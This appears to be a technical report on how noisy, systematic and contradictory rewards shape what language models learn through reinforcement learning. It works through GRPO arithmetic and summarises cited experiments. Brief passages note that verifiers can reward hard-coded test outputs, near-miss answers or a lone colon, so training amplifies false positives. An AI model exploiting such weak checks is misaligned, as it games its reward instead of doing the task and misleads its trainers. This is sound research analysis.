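# How the consistency of rewards affects what a language model learns by reinforcement learning

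## What a reward signal is and what makes it consistent

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding some of its outputs and not others, which makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. A common claim is that this works well when the rewards are consistent. For example, a model learns quickly if it is rewarded every time it writes "1+1=2", but slowly or not at all if the reward is sometimes for 2 and sometimes for 3.

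The claim is harder to test than to accept because people use "inconsistent" for different faults. A grader may make random errors, two goals may conflict, or a grader may make the same mistake every time. There is no obvious reason why a repeated mistake should do the same harm as random errors. Six cases from training practice and research test the claim: programming with randomly flipped test results, arithmetic with a checker whose errors follow a rule, maths with wrong answer keys, human raters who disagree, graders that apply several goals at once, and models rewarded for agreeing with themselves.

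### The training loop

The model being trained is the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and training shifts those probabilities. A *rollout* is one complete answer that the policy produces during training. The *reward* is the number given to a rollout, which in most cases in this report is 1 if the rollout is accepted and 0 if it is rejected. The *goal label* is a stored statement of what counts as success on the task, such as the answer key to a maths problem. A *verifier*, which can be a program, another model or a person, compares the rollout with the goal label and gives the reward.

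*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on training language models, gives a typical example. The prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy writes out its working and puts its final number in a box. A simple text-matching rule extracts that number, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77, regardless of the working. For programming, the goal label is usually a set of tests. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the policy is rewarded only if the function returns the right results for all three test inputs, 0, 1 and 10.

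A round of training has four steps, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out as follows.

1. Sampling: the policy answers the same prompt several times. It picks its words partly by chance, so the answers in this group of rollouts differ.
2. Scoring: the verifier gives each rollout its reward.
3. Normalization: the training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its neighbours.
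4. Update: the training program adjusts the policy's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

The loop then repeats with other prompts and eventually returns to the earlier ones. According to Lambert, this kind of training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. An error in how one problem is scored can therefore affect the model many times.

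The usual way to compute the advantage comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a rollout ought to do. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's own average as the yardstick:

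A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward of one rollout, m is the mean reward of its group, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gives the example of eight answers to one question, four right and four wrong. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. (The course divides by n − 1 rather than n and gets a standard deviation of 0.53, which makes the advantages slightly smaller.) If only one of the eight answers earns a reward, its advantage is about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. A wrong answer that the verifier mistakenly accepts in a group of failures receives the same +2.65.

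The advantage then sets the size and direction of the update. In *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert describes the update as the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely, multiplied by a score for how good the output was. A positive score moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative score moves them in the opposite direction. In the version of GRPO that scores only final results, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. Training usually also includes clipping, which limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from an earlier copy of itself.

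Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, the policy learns from the differences in reward between rollouts to the same prompt, not from the absolute size of the rewards. Rewards of 20 for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), who try to correct faulty rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, find that GRPO's normalization cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales them.

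The model learns nothing from the rewards when all eight answers earn the same one. If they all earn 1, every r equals m, so the top of the fraction is zero, and the bottom is also zero because the rewards have no spread. The formula is then undefined, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that with every advantage at zero, the reward part of the training objective is zero whatever the parameters are. It therefore has no slope, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, can still change the policy. The same holds when all eight answers earn 0. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, therefore discards prompts on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and keeps sampling until the batch holds only groups with both successes and failures.

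A verifier that gives the same reward to every output on every prompt is perfectly consistent, but the policy learns nothing from it. For the policy to learn, the reward must be consistent for each output and must also differ between outputs. The policy must also be able to produce both rewarded and unrewarded outputs. If 2 is the rewarded answer and the policy never gives it, the policy never receives that reward.

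Two kinds of training use this same loop. Lambert stresses that they share their algorithms and differ in the source of the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from an automatic check of the result, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes it from a model trained on people's choices between answers.

### Where a wrong reward comes from

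A reward is wrong when it differs from the *true reward*, which is the one an error-free verifier would have given. A *false positive* is an incorrect output that the verifier rewards, and a *false negative* is a correct output that it does not reward. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it does not. Youden's index measures how well a verifier distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, and equals 1 minus the sum of the two rates.

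A function can pass Lambert's Fibonacci tests by returning the stored values 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs and nonsense for all others, which is a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, illustrates a false negative with the answers "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but different as strings. Gupta and Joshi also observe that the designer decides what the true reward is. Rewarding a correct number reached through faulty reasoning is right if only the final answer matters, but it is a false positive if the reasoning matters too.

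*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies two sources of wrong rewards, which are errors in the goal label and errors in the verifier. Errors in goal labels often come from how people collected the data. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for maths and code, describes a large problem collection with many wrong questions and answers because much of it was taken from websites by text recognition and automatic parsing. If such a step changed a 77 in the answer key to 71, a verifier that compared every answer with the key correctly would still reject 77 and reward 71. Improving the verifier would not help. If the verifier instead rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2", the key is right and the error is in the comparison.

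The effect of a wrong answer key depends on what the policy writes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy's rollouts can reach the wrong answer and inactive if they can't. If no rollout ends in the wrong answer, 71, the whole group earns 0, the advantages are zero, and the prompt is wasted. If one rollout in eight ends in 71, it is the only success in its group, so it gets a large advantage and the policy is pushed strongly towards that answer.

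The distinction between label errors and verifier errors isn't always clear. *Noisy Data is Destructive* counts gaps in a test suite as label errors, while Gupta and Joshi count them as verifier errors. There is also disagreement about which kind of error is more worrying. *Noisy Data is Destructive* calls wrong labels the lasting bottleneck and says verifier errors are often fixable engineering problems. That description of verifier errors seems fair for a string comparison that mishandles a decimal point, but it is less convincing for verifiers that are themselves language models. Gupta and Joshi report that some of these can be made to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

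Verifiers also differ in the direction of their errors. Cai and colleagues report that programs that apply fixed rules tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones. This holds up as a rule of thumb, but Gupta and Joshi found exceptions for both types and concluded that what a verifier checks and who built it matter more than its type.

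Engineers prevent many inconsistent rewards by discarding problems likely to cause them. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) kept only maths problems with whole-number answers, because common checkers fail to match equivalent expressions such as (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) and (a+c)(c+b)(b+a). *AceReason-Nemotron* had another model try each question up to eight times and kept the question only if the majority answer matched the answer key. Filters like these remove bad keys, but they also remove sound problems that are hard to check or solve, which narrows the range of tasks.

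### Three faults that go by one name

*Random noise* is error that depends on chance alone. For example, a verifier might judge every answer correctly but report the opposite verdict one time in ten, at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines such error as independent of the prompt and the output, given whether the output is correct. Two identical rollouts can then earn different rewards, and nothing the policy writes makes an error more or less likely. The rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers stay the same throughout training. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, and researchers often create such noise on purpose by flipping rewards. Ordinary verifiers seldom behave this way. A program that compares text is deterministic, and Cai and colleagues, who base their corrections on the assumption, acknowledge that real errors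 can depend on content.

*Systematic error* depends on a feature of the prompt or the output. For example, a checker that rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" will do so every time. A policy trained with that checker can learn to write fractions, which makes the errors rarer without any change to the checker. False positives can become more common in the same way. Gupta and Joshi mention a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger. A policy that gets that close receives full reward, so the reward gives it no incentive to be exact. With systematic error, the error rates at the start of training can therefore be a poor guide to the rates at the end, because they change with the policy's outputs.

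*Contradictory signals* are rewards or labels that favour incompatible outputs for the same input, with nothing in the input to tell the cases apart. In the sum from the opening, the prompt is always "1+1=", but the answer key gives 2 on some occasions and 3 on others. A data set can contain both 2 and its binary form, 10, as answers to the sum without contradiction if the prompt states which notation to use, and the policy can learn both. Without that statement, the same two labels contradict each other. Similar conflicts occur by accident in real data sets. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on an openly released maths model, warns that problems with ambiguous answer formats or several valid readings lead to misjudgements that send conflicting signals during training.

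Contradictory rewards can look like random noise, because in both cases the same answer is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not. Random noise rewards 3, 7 and 40 equally often as answers to 1+1, so no wrong answer is reinforced more than the others. An answer key that alternates between 2 and 3 gives all the misplaced reward to 3. Rewards can also contradict each other without any error. If one person prefers brief answers and another wants thorough ones, both may be reporting their preference accurately, and there may be no single true reward to recover.

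### Consistent is not the same as correct

Systematic error fits the word "inconsistent" worst of the three faults. The checker that rejects "0.5" is inconsistent in the sense that it treats two equal answers differently, but it gives the same output the same reward every time. In the narrow sense, a reward is *consistent* if the same output to the same prompt always earns the same number, and *correct* if that number equals the true reward. A reward that is always correct is also consistent, because each output has only one true reward. But a consistent reward can be wrong every time, as when an answer key always gives 3 for 1+1.

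A consistent reward that ignores correctness can still look reasonable. Some researchers train with a format reward, which is given to any answer in the required layout, such as a number in a box, whether or not the number is right. This reward is easy to compute and always consistent. A reward with random errors may be wrong on any single answer, but if the errors are rare enough, right answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones. The noisy reward therefore carries more information than the format reward about whether an answer is correct.

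GRPO treats these situations identically because its formula includes the reward but not whether the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi write that the method therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. For this reason, Egashira and colleagues track two averages during training: the verifier reward, which the policy is trained to raise, and the oracle reward, which an error-free verifier would have given to the same outputs. If the answer key always gave 3, the average verifier reward could rise to 1 while the average oracle reward fell to 0. A trainer who watched only the verifier reward would see a model learning quickly from consistent rewards. Computing the oracle reward requires an error-free verifier, so Egashira and colleagues used only tasks that have one.

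## Teaching one plus one with consistent and contradictory rewards

The sum from the opening is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a policy always answers the prompt "1+1=" with either 2 or 3. This example is hypothetical, but its numbers follow from the GRPO formula and published analyses of how rewards change a policy.

### One group of eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, six 2s and two 3s. A verifier that makes no mistakes gives six rewards of 1 and two of 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so each 2 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 and each 3 gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. The gap between the two advantages is 2.31, which determines how strongly the update shifts the policy from 3 to 2.

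If the verifier rejects one of the 2s by mistake, five rewards are 1 and three are 0, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The five accepted 2s get +0.77 each, while the rejected 2 gets −1.29, the same as the two 3s. The six 2s now average +0.43, and the gap between them and the 3s falls to 1.72. The policy still moves towards 2, but about a quarter less strongly.

In this group, wrongly accepting an answer reduces the gap more than wrongly rejecting one, because one 3 is half of the 3s, whereas one 2 is only a sixth of the 2s. If the verifier accepts one of the 3s and grades everything else correctly, the gap falls to 1.51.

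Finally, suppose the verifier rewards half of the 2s and half of the 3s, so three 2s and one 3 are rewarded. Four answers get an advantage of +1 and four get −1. The average advantage is zero for both the 2s and the 3s, so the gap is zero. Each individual advantage is still large, but the pushes towards 2 and away from 2 cancel.

Each of the four gaps equals Youden's index (J) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is the average reward of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. When the verifier rejects one of the six 2s, J is 5/6 and the gap is 0.833 / 0.484 = 1.72. When it accepts one of the two 3s, J is 1/2 and the gap is 0.5 / 0.331 = 1.51.

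### How fast the wrong answer disappears

Rad and colleagues use this gap to derive how the policy changes over many rounds of training. Let p be the probability that the policy writes 3. The network computes a score z, called a logit, and converts it into p with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so training changes p by changing z.

If z rises slightly, the log-probability of 3 rises by 1 − p times that amount, and the log-probability of 2 falls by p times that amount. The update multiplies these slopes by the advantages and counts each answer as often as the policy gives it. With A₂ and A₃ for the average advantages of the two answers, the 3s contribute p(1 − p)A₃ to the change in z and the 2s contribute −p(1 − p)A₂. The sum is −p(1 − p)(A₂ − A₃), and the last bracket is the gap, J/σ. A change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so that factor appears twice in the result:

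dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here dp/dt is the change in p per round of training, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the current value of p. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, their frequency stays the same on average. If J is negative, they become more common until nearly all answers are wrong.

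Suppose the policy starts at p = 0.5 and the verifier makes both kinds of error equally often. Then p²(1 − p)² is 1/16, σ is 0.5, and the speed is 0.125 × J × η. The last column of the table comes from applying the formula from this starting point until only one answer in twenty is wrong.

| Error rate | J | Change in p per round, at p = 0.5 | Rounds until p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −0.125η | 8.3/η |
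| 20% | 0.6 | −0.075η | 18.6/η |
| 40% | 0.2 | −0.025η | 61/η |
| 50% | 0 | none | never |
| 60% | −0.2 | +0.025η | never, because p rises |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy takes about 83 rounds to learn the right answer without errors, 186 with 20% errors and 610 with 40%. The common claim that a policy learns nothing if the rewards are wrong half the time is correct. But if they are wrong 40% of the time, it still learns the right answer, although this takes more than seven times as long as it does without errors. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns.

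They also estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Judging by the table, this seems too low for later training. An error rate of 20% cuts the initial speed by 40%, which would multiply the time by 1.7, but the policy takes 2.25 times as long to reach p = 0.05. The difference comes from dividing by σ. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which magnifies the remaining differences in reward. A verifier that keeps rejecting some right answers keeps σ large, so those differences are magnified less. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' finding that, late in training, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

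The two kinds of error therefore slow learning most at different times. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers has a J of 0.5, and so does one that rejects half of all right answers. When 95% of the policy's answers are wrong, the formula gives learning about three times as fast with the second verifier as with the first. When only 5% are wrong, it gives faster learning with the first verifier, by the same ratio.

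Learning can also be slow with consistent rewards, because the policy may rarely write a 2. If the policy starts with 90% wrong answers, learning with a perfect verifier has a speed of 0.027η, about the same as with a verifier that makes 40% errors at p = 0.5. At 99% wrong answers, the speed with a perfect verifier is 0.001η.

The formula describes the average over very many answers, while a real group has perhaps eight. In each group, one answer comes out ahead by chance, so at J = 0 the policy wanders instead of standing still. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene becomes more or less common by luck. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so they are half as large in groups of 32 as in groups of eight. The formula also simplifies the policy by giving it a single score for choosing between the answers. If each answer has its own score,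 as in a real model, all the speeds double, but their signs and ratios stay the same.

Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training a model to write programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) later examined test suites that accept some faulty programs but still have a positive J. As the formula predicts, training did not make these faulty programs more common in any of three model families. But in two of them, the programs did not become rarer either, at least during the runs.

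### A careless verifier and a contradictory answer key

With only two possible answers, a contradictory answer key has nearly the same effect as the random verifier errors discussed so far. If the key gives 3 one time in five, then 2 earns a reward 80% of the time and 3 earns one 20% of the time. A verifier that errs at random in 20% of cases produces the same reward rates, so J is 0.6 in both cases.

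An answer key applies to a whole group at once, unlike random errors in individual rewards. For the group of six 2s and two 3s, a key of 2 gives advantages of +0.58 for each 2 and −1.73 for each 3. If the key is 3 on the next visit to the prompt, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, and the second update undoes the first. Over five visits with one wrong key, the advantage of a 2 exceeds that of a 3 by an average of 0.6 × 2.31 = 1.39. Random errors in 20% of the individual rewards would reduce this average to 1.26, because they also increase the spread of rewards within the group. One wrongly marked group in five is therefore slightly better for the policy than the same number of errors scattered over all groups.

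The faults differ more once the policy can give a third answer. Suppose it answers 2 in 10% of cases, 3 in another 10% and 7 in the remaining 80%, and that the answer key marks 2 as correct 70% of the time and 3 the other 30%. The average reward is then 0.7 for a 2, 0.3 for a 3 and 0 for a 7, and the policy's overall average is 0.1. Because a 3 earns more than that average, training at first makes it more common. The advantage of 3 turns negative only after the policy's average reward passes 0.3. If training stops before then, the model has learned both answers.

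If the verifier instead flips 30% of its verdicts at random, the answers 3 and 7 both get an average reward of 0.3, while the average over all answers is 0.34. The reward for 3 is below average from the start, so training never favours it.

Some randomness in the rewards may even help, because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that can take only a few values, and reports smoother and faster training. This is consistent with the formula. If the noise averages to zero, the average difference between the rewards for 2 and 3 doesn't change, and J in effect stays the same.

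### Training on contradictory labels instead

A model can also be trained on an inconsistent answer key through supervised training, which makes each answer in the data more likely, whatever the model would have written itself. Contradictions have a quite different effect there than in reinforcement learning.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual objective, called cross-entropy: make the average of −log f as small as possible, where f is the probability that the model assigns to the answer in the data. Suppose that 70% of the labels for "1+1=" are 2 and 30% are 3, and let f now be the probability of 2. The loss is

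−0.7 log f − 0.3 log(1 − f)

The slope of the loss is −0.7/f + 0.3/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.7. A model trained on 70/30 labels therefore learns to give the two answers in the same 70/30 proportion. Always answering 2 would make the loss infinite, because the model would give no probability to an answer that appears in the data. With evenly split labels, the model settles at 50/50.

With the same key as a source of rewards, the policy earns 0.7 on average for a 2 and 0.3 for a 3. Its expected reward is

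0.7f + 0.3(1 − f) = 0.3 + 0.4f

The average reward rises linearly with f, the fraction of answers that are 2, and is highest at f = 1. A policy that copied the 70/30 mixture would earn 0.58 on average, while a policy that always answers 2 earns 0.7. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) state the general result that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several outputs if they tie.

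Reinforcement learning can remove a contradiction that supervised training would preserve. This is evidence against the common claim, at least when a question has one right answer and the key is right more often than wrong. The same property is harmful when the key is usually wrong. If 70% of the keys give 3, a supervised model still answers 2 in 30% of cases, but a policy that maximizes reward eventually stops answering 2. Korbak and colleagues consider this concentration on one output a flaw, because a language model should usually keep a range of outputs even when one scores best.

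If the answer key rewards 2 and 3 equally often, the policy can still end up confidently giving only one of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy settles on one answer even if several earn the same reward. In their analysis, the push an answer receives is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a slightly more common answer gets a larger push and pulls further ahead. This only happens if the policy also gives a worse answer some of the time. If 2 and 3 are the only answers, both advantages are zero, and so is the average push. But if the policy sometimes writes 7, both 2 and 3 have positive advantages, and whichever was more common at the start tends to win, even though both earn the same reward.

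Sinha and colleagues also show that the difference from supervised training comes from the objective. They divide each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it, which cancels the extra push for common answers. Each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its average reward. In the example that is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%, the same mixture that supervised training gives. On a small two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four. The modification reduced the distance from the target distribution by about 90% on this grid, but by less than a third on a four-dimensional version. Spreading probability this way makes sense when there are several good answers, but for a sum with one right answer, the model would learn to reproduce the errors in the answer key.

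Real supervised models come close to the label mixture, but not always. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, the models stayed near an even split, giving the correct solution 49% to 51% of the probability at sizes from 418 million to about 3 billion parameters. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 55% to 57%. Krestnikov's measure divides the probability between the correct solution and every error that could have occurred, so a model that copied the frequencies in the data would score 50% in both cases.

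The derivation above treats "1+1=" as if the model learned it alone. A real network uses the same parameters for many sums, so it can learn a rule that holds across them, whether the rule is true or false. Random errors follow no such rule, which may explain why models learn them somewhat less well. But Krestnikov tried twice to trace the effect to how compactly a model can describe the errors, failed both times, and withdrew that explanation. One experiment with a single false rule also went against the pattern, with the correct answer at about 56%. There is stronger evidence that supervised training does not filter out a consistent error just because it is false. In pairwise comparisons, models trained with the false rule in 80% of solutions preferred the false solution 90% of the time.

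### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The conclusion that errors affect only the speed of learning assumes that training does not penalize changes to the policy. With a KL penalty, which usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model, errors in the reward also lower the policy's final performance.

The trade-off has an exact solution, which Korbak and colleagues explain for language models. The best policy takes each output's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(R/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. R is the output's average reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs by dividing one result by the other. For the sum, the difference in average reward between 2 and 3 is J, so

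odds of 2 against 3 = starting odds × e^(J/β)

Suppose the policy starts with even odds and the penalty weight is 0.25. With a perfect verifier, J/β is 4 and the odds of answering 2 are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the best policy answers 2 in 98% of cases. With 20% errors, that share falls to 92%. With 40% errors, J is 0.2, the odds are only 2.2 to 1, and the share is 69%. Training for longer does not help, because raising the share further would increase the penalty more than the reward.

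The result also depends on the starting model. If it answers 2 only 10% of the time, training with a perfect verifier and the same penalty raises that share to 86%. With a verifier that errs 40% of the time, the share rises only to 20%, so the trained model still answers 3 in 80% of cases, even though 2 earns a reward more often. Without the penalty, the same rewards would eventually have taught it to answer 2 every time.

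How much this matters depends on the weight. A value of 0.25 makes the effect easy to see, but GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as commonly used. With that weight and even starting odds, a J of just 0.01 would give odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of 2. The limit on the final level then doesn't matter in practice, and errors again mainly slow learning, although with a J this small the policy might take far longer to reach those odds than anyone would train it.

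The penalty also changes the outcome when the key is evenly contradictory. When 2 and 3 earn the same, J is zero and the best policy keeps the starting model's odds between them, however small the penalty's weight. Sinha and colleagues found that without a penalty, the more common answer gradually displaces the other.

These percentages are for a policy that maximizes the plain reward minus the penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1, so it at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. Rad and colleagues analyse a version with this division and find different exact levels but the same pattern. The share of wrong answers settles below its starting value if J is positive, at that value if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. Gupta and Joshi use this result to reconcile seemingly conflicting findings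 about random errors. Large losses in a run with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training need not conflict with the finding that errors only delay learning when there is no penalty.

A trainer who knows the error rates can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from each reward and divide the result by J. With 40% errors of both kinds, J is 0.2, so a reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 3 and a reward of 0 becomes −2. A right answer then gets 3 in 60% of cases and −2 in 40%, which averages 1, and a wrong answer averages 0. This is the same average gap a perfect verifier would give, and with the penalty weight of 0.25 the best policy again answers correctly 98% of the time.

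The correction makes each update less reliable, because individual rewards now range from −2 to 3, and the problem gets worse as J shrinks. At J = 0, the correction would require dividing by zero. No rescaling can recover the right answer from a key that gives 2 and 3 equally often, because the rewards contain no information about which is right. The correction must also be applied after GRPO's normalization.

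### When the prompt settles which answer counts

A note in the prompt can remove a contradiction. Suppose the rewarded answer is 2 for half of the problems in a data set and 10, its binary form, for the other half. If every prompt reads "1+1=", J is zero. If the prompts for the second half instead read "1+1 in binary =", J is 1 for both prompts, and GRPO never compares a rewarded 2 with a rewarded 10, because the two are in different groups.

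The same network answers both prompts, so an update for one can affect the other, but the two rewards need not cancel. In a simple model, the policy's preference for 10 over 2 is a + b when the prompt includes the note about notation and a − b when it does not, where a is a general preference that applies to every prompt and b is the part that depends on the note. Rewarding 10 on a binary prompt raises both a and b. Rewarding 2 on an ordinary prompt lowers a but raises b, because b is subtracted there. If the prompts are equally common, the changes in a cancel and the changes in b add up, so training strengthens the part of the preference that distinguishes the two cases.

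Both answers can still be learned when one kind of prompt is more common, but at different speeds. If 70% of the prompts are ordinary and 30% are binary, the general part shifts towards 2 at first. In this model, the preference for 2 on ordinary prompts initially grows a little more than twice as fast as the preference for 10 on binary prompts.

If the note is sometimes missing, it removes only part of the contradiction. Suppose half the problems are binary and a fifth of those lack the note. Of all the prompts without a note, one in six then has 10 as its correct answer, and the J for answering 2 on all of these prompts is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. The policy will learn to answer 2 on them and will get the unmarked binary problems wrong. Learning slows because of the contradiction that remains after the policy has taken account of everything in the prompt.

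The policy must also be able to use the cue. Krestnikov's supervised experiments test this, although their cue determined which wrong answer appeared in the data, not which answer was correct. In one version, a single visible digit in the problem selected the wrong answer from a table of ten offsets. A model with 474 million parameters gave the selected wrong answer 35% of the probability that it divided between that answer and the correct one. This share fell to 11% when the selection depended on the sum of two digits, and to 8% with three digits. The cue was always in the prompt, but the model learned less from it when it was harder to work out. A model that has seen binary numbers before can easily read a note such as "in binary". For a model that has not, the prompts with and without the note may at first act like a single prompt with contradictory answers.

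## Program-writing with test results flipped at random

The formula for the sum describes one prompt with two possible answers. Rad and colleagues tested it on a Python programming task, where every problem has many right and wrong answers and the model usually fails. They ran each program through its tests and reversed some of the results at random before using them as rewards.

### Accuracy above and below J = 0

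The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. Its training set had 10,239 programming problems, each with a description, sample inputs and outputs, and both public and hidden tests. The policy wrote eight programs for each problem. Each program earned a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that depended on whether the program was correct. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty and went through the problems twice, which took 1,410 updates.

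Rad and colleagues ran each setting five times with different random seeds and measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
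| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Accuracy changed in the direction the formula predicts, rising in every setting with a positive J and collapsing in the one with a negative J. The gain of 0.6 points at J = 0 is three or four problems out of 594, which could easily be chance. At J = −0.1, the verifier was only slightly worse than a coin toss, but the trained model solved about one of the 594 problems.

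The formula predicts the size of the changes less well. It predicts that the policy will move much more slowly at J = −0.1 than at J = 0.3, yet the loss at −0.1 was about four times the larger of the two gains at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a deteriorating model writes longer responses that run into the length limit. The training software gives a reward of 0 to any response it cuts off, which adds false negatives, so the real J may have been lower than −0.1.

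The run with J = 0.7 and the run that only rejected right programs show a similar mismatch. The formula gives them almost the same speed at the starting accuracy, but the run with J = 0.7 gained 5.8 points and the other gained 3.2. The small groups may be the reason. If the verifier rejects 70% of right programs and the policy is right 12.8% of the time, only about 4% of programs earn a reward. On a problem of average difficulty, nearly three quarters of groups of eight would then contain no reward, and the policy would learn nothing from them. With J = 0.7, this would happen in about 6% of groups.

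### Whether noise changes only the speed

The experiment is consistent with Rad and colleagues' claim of "rate, not fate" but doesn't establish it, because accuracy was still rising in all the runs with a positive J when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would have ended. By the end of training, the policy with J = 0.7 had made a little under three quarters of the gain achieved with error-free rewards, and the two policies with J = 0.3 had made 40% and 23% of it.

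Even if the claim is true, a gap can last for as long as anyone is likely to train. Once wrong answers are rare, the formula gives these approximations for their share p after t rounds:

p ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²) if the verifier never rejects a right answer

p ≈ √(b(1 − b)) / (ηJt) if it rejects a fraction b of right answers

Doubling the training time cuts the remaining errors to a quarter in the first case but only to half in the second. The next table applies the full formula to a policy that starts with half its answers wrong. The two faulty verifiers each make only one kind of error, in 10% of cases, so both have a J of 0.9.

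| Share of wrong answers | Rounds with no errors | Rounds if 10% of wrong answers earn a reward | Rounds if 10% of right answers earn none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3/η | 8.8/η | 11/η |
| 1% | 20/η | 21/η | 41/η |
| 0.1% | 63/η | 67/η | 346/η |

If training stopped when the error-free verifier had brought wrong answers down to 0.1%, the same amount of training with the verifier that rejects right answers would leave about 0.6% wrong. Reaching 0.1% with that verifier would take more than five times as much training. Even if the verifier's errors only slow learning, they can in practice keep a model that has to be right nearly every time from ever becoming good enough.

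The long-run rates do not explain why, at J = 0.3, rewarding wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones, although Rad and colleagues use them to explain it. By these rates, the run without false negatives should converge faster, but it scored lower (14.6% against 16.0%). The rates are approximations for a policy that is almost always right, and this one was still wrong about 85% of the time. The full formula, applied at the starting accuracy, does fit the order of the results. It predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast when the verifier's only errors are rejecting right programs as when its only errors are rewarding wrong ones.

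Their practical advice that false positives are especially dangerous is based on the same comparison. The difference of 1.4 points is about eight problems out of 594, which is weak evidence for a general rule. According to the formula, the advice should also reverse late in training, when most answers are right.

### Right methods that disappear

A programming problem usually has several correct solutions. Rad and colleagues extend the formula to such cases. When J is positive, a method's share of the correct answers grows if it is larger than the sum of the squared shares of all the correct methods. Suppose that 60% of the policy's correct programs sort a list first and the other 40% use a lookup table. The sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so sorting becomes more common and the lookup table less common, although both receive the same reward. With three methods at 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum is 0.38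 and only the first method's share grows.

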